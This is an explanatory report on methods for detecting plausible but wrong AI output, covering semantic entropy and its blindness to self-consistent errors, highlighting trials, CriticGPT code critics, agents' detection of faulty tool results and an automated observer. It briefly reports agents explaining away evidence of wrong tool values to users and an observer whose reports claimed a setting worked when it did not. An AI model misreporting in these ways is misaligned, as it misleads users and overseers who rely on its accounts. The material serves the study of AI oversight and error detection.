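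Asking users is more direct. The company could pick conversations at random, ask each user the next day whether the answer was right, and have specialists check the same answers against outside evidence. Being asked would make some users suspicious, so the company would have to ask about correct answers as well as wrong ones.

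## Trials of aids that try to make errors visible

Researchers and companies have tried to help readers notice errors that look like correct output by marking doubtful passages, slowing readers down, attaching sources or having a second AI system check the first. In detection theory, an aid that adds evidence about which outputs are wrong raises d′, the reader's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. An aid that only makes readers more suspicious moves the criterion, the threshold at which they judge an output wrong. An aid that reduces the effort of each check makes more checks worth doing.

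### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to answer differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for one man's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses this tendency to find confabulations, its term for answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that they depend on the random draws a model makes when it picks words. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

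The program first asks the model the same question several times, ten in the main experiments. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one answer. A language model judges whether one answer implies another. Finally, the program calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

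Here pᵢ is the probability of group i. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the program uses the share of answers in that group instead. The score is zero when all the answers have the same meaning, and with ten answers it reaches 2.30 when no two do.

Suppose a lawyer's software asks a chatbot ten times for the year of each of three court decisions.

| Case | True year | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
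|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1994 | 1994 every time | 0 |
| B | 2005 | 2003 four times, 2005 three times, 2001 twice, 1998 once | 1.28 |
| C | 1978 | 1987 every time | 0 |

For case B, the four groups contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. The score gives the lawyer a good reason to look up case B, but no reason to look up case A or case C, even though the chatbot is wrong about case C every time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school mathematics. They measured performance by AUC, as Steyvers and colleagues did for human readers. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as disagreement, and 0.70 for asking the model to assess its own answer.

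An AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. The conversion is rough because it assumes the scores follow bell curves, whereas many semantic entropy scores are exactly zero. A detector with that d′ that flagged 10% of the right answers would catch about 44% of the wrong ones. At the same 10% rate, a reader with a d′ of 0.35, the level Steyvers and colleagues found on other questions, would catch about 18%.

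Some false alarms come from how the program groups answers by meaning. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of their life. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies, then had a model split them into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. On 150 claims about 21 people, disagreement among these answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

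### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is, and a model can be certain of something false. If its training text repeated a misconception, the model may assign most of the probability to the wrong answer and keep giving it when asked again. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) says the score depends only on the model's own output probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help with systematic errors. *SAC3* (2023) had already pointed out this weakness in consistency checks, and the reverse problem, in which a correct first answer looks suspect because later attempts are wrong.

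In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers that a model gives consistently. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave an answer with the same meaning. Semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

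Part of that collapse follows from how the errors were defined. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the answers agreed, then tested a detector that looks for disagreement. These errors score close to zero, while some correct answers vary a little and score higher, so the AUC can fall below 0.5. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates the information used to define the group of errors from the test of the detector. It still finds confidently repeated errors harder to detect, and it finds that the same question can produce a repeated error in one model and a varying one in another.

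Tan and colleagues found that other signals were also weaker for repeated errors than for varying ones. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. When the test and training questions came from the same collection, the probes reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones. The internal activity therefore contains some sign of repeated errors, but detecting it requires access to the model and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

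Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. This makes it hard to apply a detector's score on one model to another. For Llama 3.1 on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for repeated ones. With those scores, its overall AUC would be about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were repeated and about 0.57 if three-quarters were.

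Recent work has mostly reduced the computation this kind of detector needs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use the probabilities from a single answer. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference from methods that need many answers. A product could run such a check on every reply. But the check still relies on the model's own probabilities, and a cruder measure based on them had AUCs of only 0.46 to 0.63 on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected.

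### Highlights, warnings and friction

A detector helps readers only if they act on what it marks. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024) describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture on "friction", meaning deliberate obstacles that make people slow down and think. Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024) reports 140 participants. Chakraborty is an executive at Accenture, which had developed the highlighting tool.

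The participants, who did business research for a living, had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received drafts by ChatGPT and could use as much of them as they liked. Orange highlighting marked statements that might be untrue, and purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources. Blue text under the draft listed material from the prompt that it had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw none.

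The control group missed 31% more errors than the groups with highlights in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The effect on omissions was much larger. The control group detected 17% of them, compared with 48% for the group with three colours and 54% for the group with two. A reader can find an omission only by comparing the draft with the prompt, and the blue list already showed the result of that comparison.

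People who saw all three colours took 43% longer than the control group on the first summary and 61% longer on the second. With two colours, the extra time was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 50 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase. The group with the most friction was slower than the group with less and found no more omissions. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the information in the highlights rather than from slowing people down. If so, the highlights raised d′.

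The result shows how readers respond to good highlights, but real tools may not place them as well. The tool in this trial was hypothetical, and people helped to place its highlights. The researchers also planted errors without highlights, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report separately how many of these each group caught. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether highlighting made people read everything more carefully or made them trust whatever had no mark. The article also doesn't report how often participants deleted correct statements, which is needed to calculate d′.

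All three groups gave about the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, one of the researchers, reads this as a sign of overconfidence. It could also mean that people corrected what the tool highlighted without learning anything general. Either way, the benefit would probably disappear if the highlights were removed.

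A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes gives less information than a highlight because it applies equally to every answer. It can shift the reader's criterion for accepting an answer, but it can't raise d′ unless it leads the reader to consult other evidence. The experts in *EduPanel* had instructions to verify the system's scores but caught only 44% of the planted errors. A warning may still help readers who underestimate the error rate and have a way to check answers, because a higher estimate of p makes more lookups worthwhile.

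Adding friction has the same limit. If software makes a lawyer wait 30 seconds before copying a list of citations, the lawyer only gets more time with text that shows no sign of error. If it instead required the lawyer to open each case before copying its citation, the lawyer would spend that time looking at evidence that could reveal an error.

### Sources and explanations

A link to a source lowers the cost of checking an answer, though it doesn't change how the answer looks. In the earlier example of the 200 citations, checking at $20 a lookup was worth the cost only at error rates of 2% or more. If links cut the cost to $5, checking is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.5%. At 1%, a lawyer with links would spend $1,000 to avoid $2,000 of damage.

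A link saves less work when the lawyer has to verify what a case held, because the lawyer still has to read the case after finding it. An unopened link or reference can do harm if readers count it in the answer's favour, as the evaluators at Aveiro often did.

Explanations are less dependable, because a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. An explanation adds evidence only if a wrong answer would cause a flaw in it that the reader can see. Neither the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested nor the trained model's arguments in the study by Wen and colleagues helped readers spot wrong answers in this way.

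For the function that counted one page too many whenever the number of records was a multiple of ten, an assistant might explain that the division gives the number of full pages and the added 1 covers the leftover records. This sounds right and describes the code accurately, but a reader who asks what happens when there are no leftover records will find the error faster in the explanation than in the code. A reader can't check an explanation that rests on "the court's reasoning in Varghese" this way, because they would need the opinion.

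### Critics trained to find bugs

Developers can also train a model to look for errors and describe them. In an early trial at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

Much of the training used planted bugs. Contractors added a subtle fault to working answers and described it as if they had found it in a review. They also tried to confirm that an existing critic missed the fault in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. They then ranked different critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic to write the kind that ranked highly.

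For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code themselves. They could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made unprompted, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, and then to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

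A critique can make an error visible by pointing to evidence already in the code. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", and it tested whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT generated a comment explaining that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. Many programmers would miss this when reading the code, but anyone can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir".

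The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the human reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable with a program that generated many candidate critiques and chose among them by predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage criticised. Raising the bonus caught more bugs and produced more false alarms, which in detection theory amounts to lowering the criterion.

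On mistakes that contractors had previously found in ChatGPT's work, CriticGPT caught more bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. CriticGPT therefore had a higher d′, at least on short pieces of code.

In another condition, contractors began with the critic's comments filled in. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own reviews. They were not more complete than the critic's, since contractors did little to recover the bugs it had missed. They often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own.

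The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to about 6% of the answers first rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, and some raters may have believed a wrong objection.

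AI review has since become routine in some companies, including the one that He and colleagues studied. Researchers have also extended AI checking to systems that act on their own.

### Agents that check their tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling other software, such as a booking system or a file store. It also has to notice when one of these tools returns something wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how well agents do this in 1,920 trials across 24 simulated tasks, including trading, travel booking and vehicle control.

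In most trials, Kraishan made one tool call fail partway through the task. In some, the tool reported an explicit error, such as a timeout or an unknown parameter. In others, it returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. In a fifth of the trials, nothing failed. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told which trials contained a fault.

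| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% | 2.0 |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 0.8 |
| A correct result | 26.8% | |

The d′ values, calculated here from Kraishan's percentages, use the last row as the false-alarm rate. The 58.8% objection rate for wrong values overstates how well agents detected errors, because they also objected to more than a quarter of the correct results. Wrong values raised the objection rate by only 32 percentage points.

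Agents seem to respond mostly to the error message. They noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at almost the same rate, although each requires a different response. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as the size of the tank when a tool reports the fuel level. Some altered values probably contradicted nothing the agent had seen, so it could not have detected them. When agents did have evidence that a value was wrong, they sometimes explained the discrepancy away to the user.

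Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was as expected. The models detected 60.6% of wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it. A short disclaimer had helped in an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, but those models only had to judge a single output on request, while Kraishan's also had a task to carry on. The studies of people differed in a similar way, since some participants only watched a display and others also had to fly. Kraishan tested one instruction on one family of models, so the result can't settle whether prompting works.

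Longer reasoning didn't help agents notice faults either. In each of three model families, Kraishan compared a version that reasons at length before acting with one that doesn't. On average, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They also changed their next action more often, and completed the tasks about equally well. The drop in noticing was clear in every analysis only for the Qwen family.

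The measure depends on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. The model that judged the messages agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of the trials both coded. The simulated tools failed in only a few ways, and a wrong value in a live system might be much closer to the right one.

### An observer for plausible false output

In most of the 22 incidents from one person's AI system, a human found the problem by reading the output. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to automate part of that reading to catch what Wu calls fail-plausible failures, such as the false report of a crisis at Hugging Face.

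The observer first applies five fixed rules, each based on past incidents. One checks for error codes in text meant for the user, another for weak sources described with phrases such as "research shows", and another for repeated filler sentences. If the text triggers a rule, a language model judges it. The model has to quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation that it can't find in the text. This makes a reported error easy to check, although an accurate quotation can still be poor evidence of an error.

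In Wu's test on stored examples, the fixed rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of four sound texts. When Wu switched off the rule that caught a known failure, the failure went undetected, which confirmed that each rule contributed to detection. The rules caught none of four plausible fabrications of new kinds, such as an invented conference acceptance.

The observer's d′ may therefore be high for familiar patterns and near zero for new ones. The samples are too small to show much more. Even rules that wrongly flagged half of all sound texts would pass four in a row about once in 16 tries. In normal operation, the language model receives only what a rule has already flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch errors the rules miss.

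Before letting the observer affect quality scores and send alerts, Wu wrote down the conditions for doing so and the method for analysing the results. This practice, called preregistration, prevents people from choosing the rules after seeing the data. During a trial run, the observer wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field. Wu fixed the rule, and 26 days then passed without a verdict.

The observer went live in late July 2026 and produced no verdicts on the 12 days that counted. With no alarms to assess, Wu reports precision, the share of alarms that are right, as undefined. No one found a failure that the observer had missed. The result supports the claim that the observer did not flood its owner with false alarms, but it can't show whether the observer would catch a real failure, because there may have been none to catch.

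Wu also found that 16 of 24 past incidents had left no text for the observer to read, for example because a job had never run. The observer itself had ten silent failures during development. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that the document had been cut off. In another, a setting meant to make its verdicts affect scores had no effect, although the reports indicated that it did. People and separate code audits found these failures, and the observer caught none of them in ordinary operation. Wu built the system, judged it and wrote the paper, with Claude's help at each stage, so independent testing would be valuable.

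### Checkers that share a blind spot

A checker helps most when it makes mistakes on different items from the system it checks. Feldman's three rounds of AI review added little because his tools did not consult a legal database.

The loss is easy to calculate for two equally good checkers that each give every item a suspicion score. If each has a sensitivity of d′, and ρ is the correlation between their scores among items of the same kind (all sound, or all wrong), the best combination of the two has

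d′(both) = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With a d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, one checker catches about 39% of errors. Adding a second, independent checker raises this to about 55%. If the correlation between the two checkers is 0.8, the second raises it only to about 41%. If the correlation is 1, the second adds nothing.

Language models from different developers share much of their training text, so their errors will overlap to some extent. Tan and colleagues tested one pair of models and found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating the same error, Llama 3.1-70B also repeated that error on only 9.6%. A program that compared the two models' answers would therefore detect a disagreement on most of these questions, but it would also detect one whenever the first model was right and the second was wrong.

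Adding a second probe, which read the internal activity of another "helper" model as it processed the answer, raised the AUC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Another test compared four helpers on science questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered. Without a helper, the AUC was 0.825. A small helper raised it to 0.836 if it came from the same model family as Qwen2.5-7B and to 0.845 if it came from a different one. Large helpers raised it to 0.869 and 0.879, respectively. For this model, the helper's size therefore mattered more than its family, adding about 0.03 to the AUC compared with about 0.01.

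A database search or a test against an independently calculated result avoids both this overlap and the problem of shared reference material that Gan and Gan describe. Such checks take more work to set up for each new task, which is why companies find a second language model attractive.

### Results with 2025 and 2026 models

Most of the gains come from older systems. Farquhar and colleagues used Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and GPT-4, and the critics that beat human reviewers belonged to the GPT-4 family. Participants at Accenture corrected drafts from a version of ChatGPT available by 2024. Tan and colleagues published in 2025 but tested 2024 models, namely Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

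Kraishan's agents ran on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, but the only aid he tried, the instruction to check, made no measurable difference. Wu's observer ran in 2026 and caught only failures it had rules for. The 2026 method from Villani and colleagues is only as accurate as slower detectors, so its advantage is speed. None of these trials measures whether people with an aid catch more of the errors made by a 2025 or 2026 model than people without one.
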